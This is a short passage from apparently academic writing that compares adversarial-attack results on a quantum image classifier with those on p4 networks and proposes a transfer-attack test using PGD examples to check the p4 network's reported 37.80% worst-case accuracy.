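These results do not directly contradict those for p4 networks. The quantum classifier is a very different model, and the strongest attacks came from substitute models that used the same ring samples. Attacks from ordinary convolutional networks, which altered the original pixels, were weaker. Krumtünger and colleagues did not test attacks with full access to the quantum classifier, leaving them for future work.

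The same kind of test would take little work to run on Wang and colleagues' networks. PGD fools their ordinary ten-layer network on nearly every image at ε = 0.05, and the resulting images could serve as transferred attacks on the p4 network. If any of them fooled the p4 network where PGD had failed, that network's true worst-case accuracy would be below the reported 37.80%.
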